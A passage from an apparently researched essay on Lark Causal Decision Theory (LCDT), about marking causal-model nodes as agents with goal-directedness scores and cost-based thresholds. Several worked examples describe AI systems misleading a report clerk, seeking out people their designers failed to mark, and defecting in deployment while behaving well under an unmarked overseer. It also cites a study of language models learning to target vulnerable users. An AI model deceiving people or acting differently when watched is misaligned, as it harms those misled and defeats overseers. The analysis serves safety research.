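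Dividing a person's choices over time has the reverse effect. Suppose a shopper makes a thousand purchases, each between two brands, after seeing an advertisement for one of them chosen at random, and buys the advertised brand 55% of the time. The purchases together score 5 nats towards following the advertisements, but each one scores only 0.005 nats. With any threshold between those two values, the shopper counts as an agent when drawn as one node but not when drawn as a thousand. An LCDT system using the thousand-node model would count its influence on every purchase and have an incentive to mislead the shopper each time.

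With MEG, an observer can score a group of decisions together. A designer could therefore mark all thousand nodes based on their joint score, if someone had already worked out that the nodes belong to the same person.

Even when everyone agrees on which nodes are agents, severing a system's influence on them can make the result depend on how the model is drawn. Collman imagined an LCDT system that could burn a kite a person was about to fly. In one model, the kite exists if the system hasn't burned it. In another, it exists if the person is able to fly it. The two models should be equivalent. But once the system severs its influence on the person, burning the kite destroys it only in the first model.

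Holtman replied that such a model would still give an answer for every act, though perhaps a strange one. In his version, the system expects the person to act as if they were flying a kite that isn't there. Hubinger was willing to accept this incoherence because it appears only when the system decides and doesn't affect what it learns. That may be good enough for a system that only imitates HCH, but a system acting in the world would choose its actions based on a kite that doesn't exist.

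### Whether there is an objective score

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from cases like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples describe a mouse or an object that can't affect whether it reaches its supposed goal. In these cases, they say, random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour, so an unqualified definition would be too permissive. MEG gives a score of zero to decisions without influence, which deals with some of these examples better than others.

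In the grid with no cheese, the score is zero whether the mouse is wandering or searching for cheese. That is right for the wandering mouse but wrong for the searching one, which someone could lure with a false scent. The modeller can fix this by including the possibility of cheese. If cheese is present half the time and the mouse always goes to it when it is there, the score is 0.35.

The cheese-craving stone has only one option, staying where it is, so its score is zero (log 1 = 0). But if a modeller also lists moves that the stone can't make, the stone, like the lectern, scores 0.69 or more towards staying put.

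The black hole gives a score of zero only if the target is whether the mouse ends up in it. If the model also records which side the mouse entered from, a preference for one side could predict the mouse's moves and raise the score. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the set-up matters here.

The theorem about influence doesn't help determine how specific a goal is. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition. MEG gives two goals the same score when they predict the same behaviour, so it can distinguish them only in a situation where their predictions differ. This matters for LCDT because a more specific target can raise the score, as it did for the mouse with two pieces of cheese.

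With two mice, the theorem applies only in special cases. If one mouse always gets to the cheese first, the other can't affect who eats it, so its score for eating the cheese is zero. The losing mouse would score 0.69 beside a slower rival. The mice's moves are also harder to interpret when each responds to the other. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, it may be bluffing.

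Rajcic and Søgaard's examples show that a score depends on both the system and the model used to describe it. Two observers who use the same model and targets will calculate the same score, but they have no neutral way to choose the model. Rajcic and Søgaard don't call the measures fundamentally misguided, and would accept them as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions openly and use the measures only where those assumptions fit. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents, though they concede that such simulations could go out of date as people find new uses for AI systems.

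Abel and colleagues extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They take the conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran and his co-authors proposed and divide them into four. They argue that to decide whether a system meets these conditions, an observer needs a "reference frame" made up of four choices: where the system ends, which causal variables to use, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting.

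The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a learning system could take in a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Moving a random number generator across the boundary can change a MEG score completely. If a mouse tosses a coin to decide which way to go, its moves look random and it scores zero. If the coin is a separate node that the mouse observes, and the targets include it, the mouse follows the coin perfectly and scores 0.69.

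They quote Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledged that their own test for agents depends on which variables the model includes. For example, the thermometer became a decision when the modeller left out its blueprint. A fixed policy that takes different actions in different states is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the observer regards the policy as a single unchanging rule. The frozen Go network is therefore adaptive on the first reading but not on the second.

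Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Their comparison with reference frames is therefore incomplete. Physics has equations for converting a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has provided such equations for agency. A designer who settles on a threshold of 0.5 nats for one causal model has no way to work out the equivalent threshold for a more detailed model of the same world.

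They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong when the observer has a purpose. Following Dennett, they suggest that one might choose the frame that predicts or explains best, but this could be a mistake for LCDT. The model that predicts a person most accurately may well follow individual nerve cells, as Nozick's Martians would, and the person would no longer appear in it as a single node. A designer who wants the system to stop manipulating people needs a model that represents each person as a single node, even if a finer model would predict them better.

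## Choosing the threshold

Once a designer has settled on a causal model, the threshold determines which errors occur in marking nodes as agents. Raising it causes more agents to be missed, leaving the system free to manipulate them, while lowering it causes more non-agents to be marked as agents, making the system less useful. The best threshold therefore depends on how bad each error is.

### Weighing the two errors

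Any classifier faces this problem when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The standard answer, given in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. Nobody appears to have applied this to LCDT, so the costs below are invented and the worked examples are short calculations.

Let p be the probability that a node is an agent. Leaving it unmarked has an expected cost of p × c_missed, and marking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false. Marking is cheaper when

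p > c_false / (c_false + c_missed)

If missing an agent is as bad as marking a non-agent, the designer should mark any node that is more likely than not to be an agent. If missing an agent is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

Marking a real agent also makes the system less useful, because the system then assigns no value to asking that person to open a door. c_missed should therefore be the harm from leaving the agent unmarked minus the usefulness lost by marking it. With a harm of 100 and a loss of 1, c_missed is 99. If the loss is greater than the harm, leaving the node unmarked is better even when it is certainly an agent. This could be true of a chess program that the system plays only for practice.

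The harm from mislabeling a node varies between nodes, so a single threshold for the whole model is a simplification. Manipulating a surgeon's decision could do far more damage than manipulating a pigeon's, so a designer might mark the surgeon's node as an agent at a probability of 1% and the pigeon's at 10%.

The formula also assumes that the losses from separate errors add up. This fits Koen Holtman's view that imperfect marking still suppresses some manipulation, but not a guarantee about all agents, because one missed agent breaks the guarantee. Suppose a model has 500 unmarked nodes, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being an agent. Each is below the 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one is an agent is 92%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the designer would have to mark every node whose chance of being an agent is above about 0.01%.

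### What caution costs

A 1% threshold, which treats missing an agent as 99 times as bad as marking a non-agent, leads to many false agents. If 200 nodes each have a 2% chance of being an agent, about four of them are agents and 196 are not. Marking them all gives an expected loss of 196, while leaving them all unmarked gives 4 × 99 = 396. The designer should mark them, but the system will then ignore its influence on about 196 ordinary things, which might include thermostats, door sensors and the program that scores its work.

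These numbers can understate the damage to planning, because one false agent can block a whole plan. Suppose the designer has wrongly marked one non-agent in ten as an agent, and a plan works through a chain of ten non-agents. The chance that the chain contains no false agent is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. But a second false agent in the same chain does no further harm to that plan, because the system already ignores everything it could achieve through the first.

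Marking a node as an agent can make a system less capable even when the mark is correct. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman expected LCDT to leave a system with a "hugely impaired planning ability" on ordinary multi-step problems. Joe Collman went further, arguing that almost any real action changes what some agent will be able to do later, so a system that must believe it never changes any agent's options would have to believe that its actions achieve nothing. Shimi and Hubinger's side replied that a system which only imitates doesn't need to change anyone's options. Marking doubtful nodes as agents therefore impairs an imitator much less than a system that runs a warehouse, provided that no node between the imitator's output and the comparison that scores it is wrongly marked as an agent.

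Holtman pointed out that a single node may represent a large part of the surroundings, including vases, conveyor belts and people. If the designer marks this node as an agent, the system ignores its own influence on the conveyor belts, but if the designer leaves it unmarked, the system can manipulate the people. No threshold solves this, and Holtman suggested splitting the node so that the people are separate.

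### Why MEG is not a probability

The cost rule uses the probability that a node is an agent, but a MEG score measures evidence against random behaviour. To turn that evidence into a probability, an observer also needs a prior probability that the node is an agent.

Suppose the odds that a mouse is seeking cheese start at 1:20, or about 5%. Raising them to 20:1, or about 95%, means multiplying them by 400, which takes 6.0 nats of evidence (the natural logarithm of 400). If the mouse succeeds 80% of the time, each decision supplies 0.19 nats and the observer needs about 31 decisions on average, but if it succeeds 55% of the time, each decision supplies only 0.005 nats and the observer needs about 1,200.

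This calculation assumes that the observer names the goal and the success rate in advance. An observer who starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs about 41 decisions for the first mouse instead of 31.

If missing an agent is 99 times as bad as marking a non-agent, the threshold is 1%. A starting probability of 5% is already above that, so the designer should mark the mouse as an agent before seeing it move, and would need evidence against agency to leave it unmarked. MEG can't provide that evidence because it is never negative.

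Comparing random movement with one definite hypothesis can lower the probability of that hypothesis. Suppose the only alternative to random movement is that the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. If the mouse moves at random, each decision gives an average of 0.22 nats of evidence against that alternative, and about seven decisions lower its probability from 5% to 1%.

The score can also overstate the evidence for agency when the likely alternative isn't random behaviour. A working thermostat scores 0.69 nats per decision compared with random switching, so nine correct decisions would raise the odds of agency from 1:20 to more than 20:1. But the likely alternative is that the thermostat follows a simple heating rule, which predicts its behaviour just as well as a goal does. Compared with that rule, no number of correct decisions is evidence of agency, so the odds stay at 1:20.

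### A threshold on evidence or on degree

With enough data, almost any node passes a threshold on total evidence, even if it is only very slightly goal-directed, because hardly any real node is perfectly random. Suppose a mechanical bias makes a node reach a particular outcome 50.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Each decision supplies about 0.000002 nats of evidence, so after roughly three million decisions an observer has 6 nats and can be confident that the node's behaviour isn't purely random.

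A threshold on degree avoids this. For example, a designer could count any node that scores at least 0.1 nats per decision as an agent. With two equally likely outcomes, that means succeeding at least 72% of the time (or at most 28%, since MEG also counts avoidance). More data then makes the estimate more precise without pushing the score upwards.

The two kinds of threshold can give opposite results. Suppose a bacterium makes six of its first ten runs towards the sugar. That is 0.2 nats of evidence, so the bacterium fails a threshold of 5 nats. If it makes 600 of its first thousand runs towards the sugar, the total is 20 nats and it passes.

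The cost rule also applies to the threshold on degree. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, then after six successes in ten runs there is still an 18% chance that the bacterium's true success rate is at least 72% or at most 28%. That is well above 1%, so the designer should mark the bacterium. After 600 successes in a thousand runs, the chance is far below one in a million, so the designer should leave it unmarked.

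The second approach makes more sense for LCDT. It lets the designer treat a node cautiously while little is known about it, and remove the mark once the data show that the node is only weakly goal-directed. But it requires two thresholds, one for how goal-directed a node must be to count as an agent, and another for how probable it must be that the node meets that standard before the designer marks it. How harmful each of the two errors would be determines only the probability threshold.

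### Five nats in CliffWorld

Whether a policy passes a threshold also depends on the version of MEG. In the CliffWorld experiments, MacDermott and colleagues measured ε-greedy policies, which act at random a fraction ε of the time. With the grid's actual reward as the utility function, the highest score was 2.4 nats, so none would pass a threshold of 5 nats. When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the policies with ε up to 0.4 would pass.

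These are the same policies in the same grid. A designer using the known reward could still separate the first four policies from the rest, but only with a threshold above 0.20 and no higher than 0.50. So a threshold that works for one version of the score may not work for the other.

The search's results vary between runs, but this hardly matters for a threshold of 5 nats. MacDermott and colleagues report a spread of 0.08 around the score of 6.2 at ε = 0.4 and 0.06 around 2.9 at ε = 0.5. For the optimal policy with a single goal square, the spread was 2.6 around a score of 34.3, so with a threshold of 34, that policy could count as an agent in one run and not in another.

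### Learning the threshold from examples

A designer could collect nodes that everybody agrees are or are not agents, score them, and count the errors at each possible threshold. Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, already has tools for this, and its documentation shows how to tune a classifier's threshold on German credit data when each kind of error has a fixed cost.

Five nodes are enough to show the method. The agents here are the person asked to open a door (0.37 nats per decision) and the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time (0.19). The non-agents are a working thermostat (0.69), a thermostat stuck at one of ten settings (2.30) and a fair coin (0).

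| Threshold, in nats | Missed agents | False agents | Cost if a missed agent costs 99 | Cost if both errors cost 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 101 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 199 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 198 | 2 |

When the penalty for missing an agent is 99, a threshold of 0.1 is best, even though it marks both thermostats as agents. When both kinds of error have the same penalty, a threshold of 0.1 does no better than a threshold of 3, which marks nothing. The results are poor because both thermostats score higher than both agents.

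A real calibration would need many more examples. To be 95% confident that a threshold misses fewer than 1% of agents, a designer would have to test it on about 300 randomly chosen agents and find no misses. The test agents would also have to resemble those in the system's model. Alert adults and lecterns are easy to label, but a threshold that separates them may not classify bacteria or pricing programs correctly.

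Labelled examples can also turn scores into probabilities. If half the labelled nodes that score about 0.3 are agents, a new node with that score has a 50% chance of being one, as long as agents are as common in the system's model as among the labelled nodes. But if half of all the labelled nodes are agents and only 1% of the nodes in the system's model are, the same score corresponds to a probability of only about 1%.

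In a related result, Elkan proves that a designer can make an ordinary method for training a classifier account for one kind of error being worse than the other by changing the proportion of negative examples. To move the threshold from 50% to 1%, the designer would keep only one in 99 non-agents in the training set.

### Classifiers trained to detect goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train classifiers of this kind without asking anyone to label agents. They produce the examples themselves, by generating policies in three ways:

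- choose every action at random;
- give every state or transition a random reward, then find a policy that is close to optimal;
- give only a few states or transitions a reward, then find a policy that is close to optimal.

They expect the last method to produce the most goal-directed policies, because a system with few rewards has to look further ahead to reach them. They compare two methods at a time and define a policy's goal-directedness G as the probability that the more goal-directed method would produce it, divided by the probability that the other would.

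Calculating G directly is impractical, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives probability q that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, then G = q/(1 − q). Unlike MEG, G can count against agency, because it is below 1 when the less goal-directed method is the more likely source.

The classifier's output, q, still isn't the probability that the cost rule requires, because using equal numbers of agents and non-agents sets the prior odds to even. If q is 0.9, G is 9. If only one node in a hundred is an agent, multiplying the prior odds of 1:99 by G gives 9:99, a probability of about 8%.

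Xu and Rivera first tested the method on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that were optimal for some reward did so less often than random ones and tended to keep more states within reach. But the classifiers couldn't reliably separate policies trained on few rewards from policies trained on many. Even telling optimal policies from random ones was harder in environments with less structure.

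Xu and Rivera then used a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. Their classifiers learned to separate policies trained on few rewards from policies trained on many. But when working policies were damaged by changing 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated them about as goal-directed as the originals. The ratings also stayed the same when Xu and Rivera changed all the actions but kept the taxi staying put in the same places. They concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting how often the taxi stayed put, and they call these experiments inconclusive.

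For language models, they replaced rewards with training signals. They fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token and others from one random token in each sequence. A classifier then examined the models' activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. Among models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, it rated those trained on one token highest, those trained on ten lower, and those trained on all of them lowest.

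Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the models trained on every token. They also tried a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and gives one training signal per sequence. The classifier labelled this model as sparsely trained with about 66% accuracy, a result they call tentative.

This shows that activations contain some trace of how a model was trained, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier detects goals. A model that learns from one token in each sequence is still learning to predict text, and nobody checked whether it pursued anything more persistently than the other models did. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth for goal-directedness outside toy examples.

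A classifier with 70% accuracy would also not change how most nodes are marked. Suppose it is right 70% of the time about agents and non-agents alike, and a node starts with odds of 1:20. A verdict of "agent" raises the node's probability to 10%, and a verdict of "non-agent" lowers it to 2%. Both are above 1%, so a cautious designer would mark the node either way.

### The probing experiment

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can work. They trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved separating two groups of points that a straight boundary could divide. They then used a second classifier to predict, from each network's raw weights, which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for reliable statistics, neither a linear nor a nonlinear classifier did better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly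 encoded in a network, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard asked which of two goals a network had, while Xu and Rivera asked how sparse a network's training signal was, so the experiment does not test Xu and Rivera's claim. Two networks can be equally goal-directed and have different goals, and LCDT depends only on whether a node is an agent.

The inputs also differed. Separately trained networks can arrange the same computation in different ways, which makes their raw weights hard to compare. For example, a network's ten hidden units can be put in about 3.6 million orders without changing any output. Xu and Rivera avoided much of this problem by comparing activations from versions of one model, whose units began in the same order.

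The second classifier could also have scored at chance because of its built-in biases. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this possibility, although they think the real reason is that goals have no unique encoding. But if the two tasks require different boundaries, the weights must contain enough information to tell the tasks apart, since anyone could use them to run the network and see which points it separates.

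The experiment is still a useful warning for anyone who hopes to train a detector on some networks and use it on unrelated ones. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they haven't shown that their classifier works on other types of model. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue, independently of the experiment, that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that reliably finds cheese may be looking only for something yellow, in which case a yellow sponge could easily mislead it. A detector that looked inside the mouse for the idea of cheese would find nothing, even though the mouse is an agent.

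### Copying people's judgement

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger hoped to get the marks in other ways. They suggest that a system's model of the world might come to include the concept of an agent by itself, because the concept is natural. They think this is especially likely for large language models, which have to reproduce many texts that rely on the concept. But a model could have the concept without applying it to the right nodes, so a designer would still have to check the marks.

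They also suggest training the system to copy how people use the intentional stance. They expect this to err on the side of marking nodes as agents, because people tend to see agents where there are none, though they give no evidence for that. If they are right, the cost rule favours this bias when missing an agent is a worse error than marking a non-agent.

Copying people could still be the wrong bias in particular cases. People may readily credit a toy robot with wishes because it has a face, and overlook a pricing program that has no face but responds to false information about its competitors. A system that copied them would then count the robot as an agent and miss the program. If it copied casual speech, it might even count lightning as an agent, as Dennett's electrician would. It would be better to copy what people do when they have to predict something and would lose by getting it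 wrong.

A designer could ask many people whether each node is an agent and use the proportion who say yes as its score. A threshold of 1% would mark any node that at least one person in a hundred calls an agent. But this proportion measures disagreement among people, and it equals the probability that the node is an agent only if their judgements are well calibrated.

### Referring the middle cases

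A designer could also use two thresholds, marking nodes above the higher one as agents, leaving nodes below the lower one unmarked, and asking a person about the rest. Both thresholds depend on the losses. Suppose again that a missed agent is a loss of 99 and a false agent is a loss of 1, and that asking a person is a loss of 0.1 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that a node is an agent, asking has a lower expected loss than leaving the node unmarked when 99p is greater than 0.1, and a lower expected loss than marking it when 1 − p is greater than 0.1. The designer should therefore ask when p is between about 0.1% and 90%.

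The range is this wide because the penalty for asking is small and the person never makes a mistake. If the penalty is 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.5% and 50%. If the penalty is 0.1 but the person fails to recognise one agent in twenty, the upper limit falls from 90% to about 15%. Above that limit, marking the node is safer than relying on the person's answer.

In a model with a million nodes, even a narrow range that contains only 2% of them would leave someone 20,000 nodes to judge. Many will be borderline cases, where there may be no fact about whether the node is an agent. It would be more useful to ask the person whether the system could gain by misleading the node, and how much harm that would do.

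The designer can't let an LCDT system decide when to ask a person about a node. The system assumes that its acts can't influence an agent, and the person is an agent, so it would see no point in asking. The referral has to be part of the procedure that marks the nodes, before the system uses the model to choose an act. The system then has no incentive to influence the answers, provided that the designer has marked the person who gives them as an agent.

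## What the rule does with nodes near the threshold

Wherever a designer puts the threshold, some nodes will score just above it and others just below. Suppose an AI system writes reports for a clerk, who approves or rejects them. The clerk approves a misleading report with probability 0.9 and an honest one with probability 0.4. Approval adds 10 to the system's utility, and misleading the clerk subtracts 1, perhaps because it takes extra work. This example and the calculations below are illustrations, not published results.

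If the clerk's node is unmarked, LCDT treats it as CDT would. A misleading report scores 9 − 1 = 8 and an honest one scores 4, so the system misleads the clerk. If the node is marked, the system severs the link from its report to the clerk and gives approval a fixed probability. With a prior of 0.2 on misleading, that probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. An honest report then scores 5 and a misleading one scores 4, so the system reports honestly.

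A small change in the prior can switch the system from misleading the clerk to being honest. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 nats per decision and the targets include both the report and the clerk's verdict. The clerk's score is the average of 0.37 nats for misleading reports and 0.02 for honest ones, weighted by the prior probability of each. If the prior probability of a misleading report is one in five, the score is 0.09 and the clerk is a missed agent. If it is one in four, the score is 0.11 and the clerk counts as an agent. Oddly, the system becomes honest when it expects to mislead more often, although the clerk is exactly as easy to mislead as before.

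Marking the clerk removes the system's gain from deception but doesn't give the system a reason to be honest. It prefers the honest report only because the misleading one takes 1 more unit of effort. If both reports took the same effort, it would be indifferent, and if the honest report took more, it would send the misleading one.

### Just below the threshold

LCDT gives a missed agent no protection. The worry is that a capable system will also seek out such agents, because it compares many routes to its goal and the marks make every other person look impossible to influence. The argument has four premises:

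1. Some people who are easy to influence score below the threshold.
2. The system can choose between routes, and its model shows how the unmarked nodes respond.
3. Influencing a missed agent is worth more to it than any other route.
4. It takes the route with the highest expected value.

LCDT guarantees premise 4. The others hold only in some conditions.

A low score puts some limit on influence. If misleading and honest reports are equally common, a clerk who scores below 0.1 nats can be at most about 44 percentage points more likely to approve one kind than the other. But in the example, misleading an unmarked clerk benefits the system whenever the difference is more than 10 points. To mark every such clerk, the designer would need a threshold of 0.005 nats. In general, if misleading lowers the system's payoff by c and approval raises it by B, the threshold has to be about ½ × (c/B)². If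 approval were worth 100 in the example, the threshold would be 0.00005 nats, and the designer would mark almost everything that responds to the system at all.

The limit is weaker when misleading reports are rare. If one report in ten is misleading, a clerk who approves every misleading report and tosses a coin over honest ones scores only 0.07 nats, even though a misleading report raises the chance of approval by 50 percentage points. The score also depends on the choice of targets. If the designer leaves out the report and scores the original clerk only on whether approval happens, the score is zero, because the clerk approves half of all reports. So premise 1 is plausible, especially for kinds of manipulation the system has seldom tried.

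Premise 2 makes the most difference. Suppose there are thirty clerks like the original one, and the designer misses each independently with a probability of 5%. If the system has to use whichever clerk is on duty, it misleads 5% of the time. If it can pick the clerk, it misleads whenever the designer has missed at least one of the thirty, a 79% chance. A CDT system would have no preference among thirty identical clerks, but an LCDT system would give up as much as 3 to reach a missed one, since that clerk offers 8 and the others offer 5.

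Koen Holtman is therefore right that imperfect marking still suppresses some manipulation, as long as the system can't choose its route. If it can, the marked clerks are still safe, but nearly as many misleading reports may get through, all of them through clerks the designer missed.

Premise 3 fails if a better honest route exists. If the system could send an honest report to an automatic checker, with an expected value of 9, it would do that and leave the missed clerk alone. A designer can therefore reduce the danger by making honest routes more rewarding, without changing the marks.

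Some experimental evidence suggests that optimisation finds the few people who can be influenced. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

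None of these models used LCDT. They learned directly from what earned good feedback, whereas an LCDT system works from its causal model, so it can exploit a clerk's weakness only if the causal model includes that weakness. A good causal model probably would, because LCDT allows the system to learn accurately between decisions. The 2% were also unusually vulnerable, while a missed agent may be no more vulnerable than anyone else. The experiment makes it more plausible that a system would use any agents its designer missed, but it doesn't show how many a designer would miss.

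### Just above the threshold

If the clerk scores slightly higher, the system ignores real effects. Suppose the system has a third option, filing no report, which saves 2 in effort. The clerk can't approve a report that was never filed, but if the prior gives this option no weight, the marked clerk's chance of approving stays at 0.5 whatever the system does.

| Act | Value with the clerk unmarked | Value with the clerk marked |
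| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading report | 8 | 4 |
| Honest report | 4 | 5 |
| No report | 2 | 7 |

The system files nothing and still expects approval half the time. Joe Collman's burnt-kite example, from the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, has the same structure. A person can move a kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, and the three are initially equally likely. The system's prior probability of burning the kite is 10%, and without a kite the person can only gesticulate. The system therefore assigns a fixed probability of 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6 to the person flying the kite. If it burns the kite, it is certain that the kite is gone but still 60% confident that somebody is flying it.

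Collman argued that a system can consistently suppose that its acts don't affect which option a person picks, because this only requires the person to think in a strange way. But it can't consistently suppose that its acts don't affect which options the person has. To suppose this, it must either believe that setting fire to the kite does nothing or hold contradictory beliefs.

Adam Shimi replied that the edited model isn't incoherent. The system has cut the link and given the person a new distribution, and nothing left in the model shows that a link is missing. Another commenter doubted this, since any system able to build a causal model could work out that a link should be there. Hubinger accepted the incoherence and asked what harm it would do.

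Collman and Holtman disagree less than it seems. Collman later agreed that such models are coherent in their own terms, and said he had meant that they don't correspond to any distribution over real worlds. His remaining worry was "garbage in, garbage out", which Holtman shared. Holtman is right that the model always yields a score for every act, however odd, but that doesn't make the scores good. He mentioned the danger that an edited model will feed its components inputs unlike any they were trained on. In the clerk's case, a component that learned to predict what follows an approval would have no examples of approvals without a report.

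Holtman also thought the right distortion could usefully suppress a dangerous incentive in a system that otherwise does its job fairly well. His own designs change only the software that the system has in the planning model, which he considers more plausible than a person flying a nonexistent kite.

Whether the oddity leads to a bad decision depends on what the system values. Suppose it values a project being funded, which requires both a report on file and the clerk's approval. Filing nothing then rules out funding and scores only 2, while an honest report still scores 5. In the model, the clerk may still approve a missing report, but the system also takes into account the report's direct effect on funding, which doesn't pass through the clerk.

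Collman suggested removing the contradiction by adding a node right after the system's decision to represent how the act changes the person's options. The designer routes all the act's consequences through this node and treats it as part of the agent. The beliefs are then consistent, but the system predicts that its attempt to burn the kite will fail. In the clerk's case, it would expect a report to be on file even if it filed none, so filing nothing would score 7 again. The consistent model leads to a worse decision than the contradictory one. Collman worried that this repair would leave a system thinking that its actions do almost nothing.

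### Harm to the people it ignores

Collman also argued that an LCDT system would accept serious harm to agents for a tiny gain elsewhere. Suppose a new report layout adds 0.1 to the system's utility but is so tedious that the clerk has a 50% chance of resigning, which would subtract 100. A CDT system calculates an expected loss of 50 from the resignation and keeps the old layout. If the resignation is marked as an agent's decision, an LCDT system treats it as unaffected by the layout and adopts the new one.

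The argument doesn't cover every harm to a person. If the layout gave the clerk headaches and the model had a separate node for them, no decision would come between the act and the headaches, so the system would count them. It would not count them if the model had a single node for everything about the clerk.

Hubinger replied that the problem doesn't arise for a system whose goal is to imitate HCH. The only thing of value that such a system can affect without going through an agent is the difference between its output and HCH's. A report-writer could work the same way if its reward came from matching the reports of a careful human writer. The clerk's verdict wouldn't affect the reward, so it wouldn't matter which side of the threshold the clerk fell on.

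Shimi granted that an agent using LCDT doesn't reason sensibly about acts that change people's options, but thought that an imitator wouldn't need to. Collman answered that imitation will change people's options at least slightly, even though it may not need to. Both claims can be true. The slight changes don't affect what the imitator chooses, so its choices stay sensible, but real people's options still change.

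*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes a method that also gives the protected variable a fixed distribution, the one it would have under a default act. If the default is an honest report, the clerk's probability of approving is fixed at 0.4. Honesty then scores 4 and misleading scores 3, so the choice is the same as under LCDT. The paper warns that such a system can still affect the variable as a side effect, so removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the variable is "stable", meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. It compares a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure at the right spots, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

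The clerk's verdicts may well be stable in this sense, because few accidental changes of wording would mislead anyone. The clerk's decision to stay in the job is less stable. The paper suggests that political beliefs are fairly stable, but says that proving stability is unsolved. It is useful to know whether a node close to the threshold is stable, because marking an unstable one replaces the danger of manipulation with the danger of neglect.

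A marked agent isn't completely safe from exploitation either, since the system can still predict its actions. Holtman gave the example of an AI footballer shooting at a human goalkeeper. The footballer is stronger on the left, so the goalkeeper expects a shot to the left and is likely to move that way. The footballer treats this as fixed and may shoot to the right, which Holtman regarded as a form of deception. He later conceded that in a single shot the two players move at the same time, so there is no link to sever, and that the example needs a goalkeeper who learns from earlier shots. Shimi said that even this wouldn't be deception, because the shot openly shows the system's objective.

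### When the overseer is the missed agent

Hubinger generally answered complaints about bad behaviour by saying that the behaviour would appear in training, where a developer could correct it. This answer relies on the system ignoring its influence on whoever is watching. If the designer failed to identify the watcher as an agent, the system has the usual reasons to behave well while being watched.

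In the test problem where defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, the system always defects if the overseer is marked, so the fault is immediately visible. If the overseer is unmarked, the system chooses the probability of defecting that earns the most on average. The table assumes one training point, followed by the deployment points.

| Deployment points | Chance of defecting in training | Chance of defecting later, if it passes training |
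| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 24% | 93% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% |

If the system has a 5% chance of defecting in each training run, a developer who does sixty runs would still have about a 95% chance of finding the fault. This works only because the system can't recognise training. If it could, and the overseer was unmarked, it would never defect in training and always defect in deployment.

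Even a correct mark gives less assurance when the system can recognise training. If the link to the overseer is cut, every act at a training point scores the same, so the system's behaviour there depends on how it breaks ties. It then no longer follows that the system defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training, as Hubinger's formula states. The developer may still see only good behaviour, even though the system isn't hiding anything.

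The clerk makes a particularly bad overseer because the clerk approves misleading reports more readily than accurate ones. If 20% of all reports are misleading, 36% of approved reports are. If a developer used the clerk's verdicts to judge the system in training, rewarding approval would therefore train the system to mislead. If the clerk is also unmarked, the system plans to get those approvals.

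A second overseer who is marked, such as an auditor, could help. The system would have no reason to hide its treatment of the clerk from the auditor, who could then compare the reports with the facts. This works only if the auditor doesn't rely on the same misleading report. It's also possible that no overseer will be marked. Overseers who do similar work in the same causal model will have similar scores, so if one falls below the threshold, the others may too. If a designer had a 5% chance of missing each of three overseers, the chance of missing all three would be one in 8,000 if the misses were independent, but similar scores make it higher.

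Hubinger's reply holds for bad behaviour towards marked agents when the system can't recognise training, but it doesn't show that the marks themselves are right. Failing to mark an overseer also hides the signs of that error, so the developer has to check the overseers' marks another way. The simplest is to mark every overseer by hand, whatever they score.

### Acts that change a score

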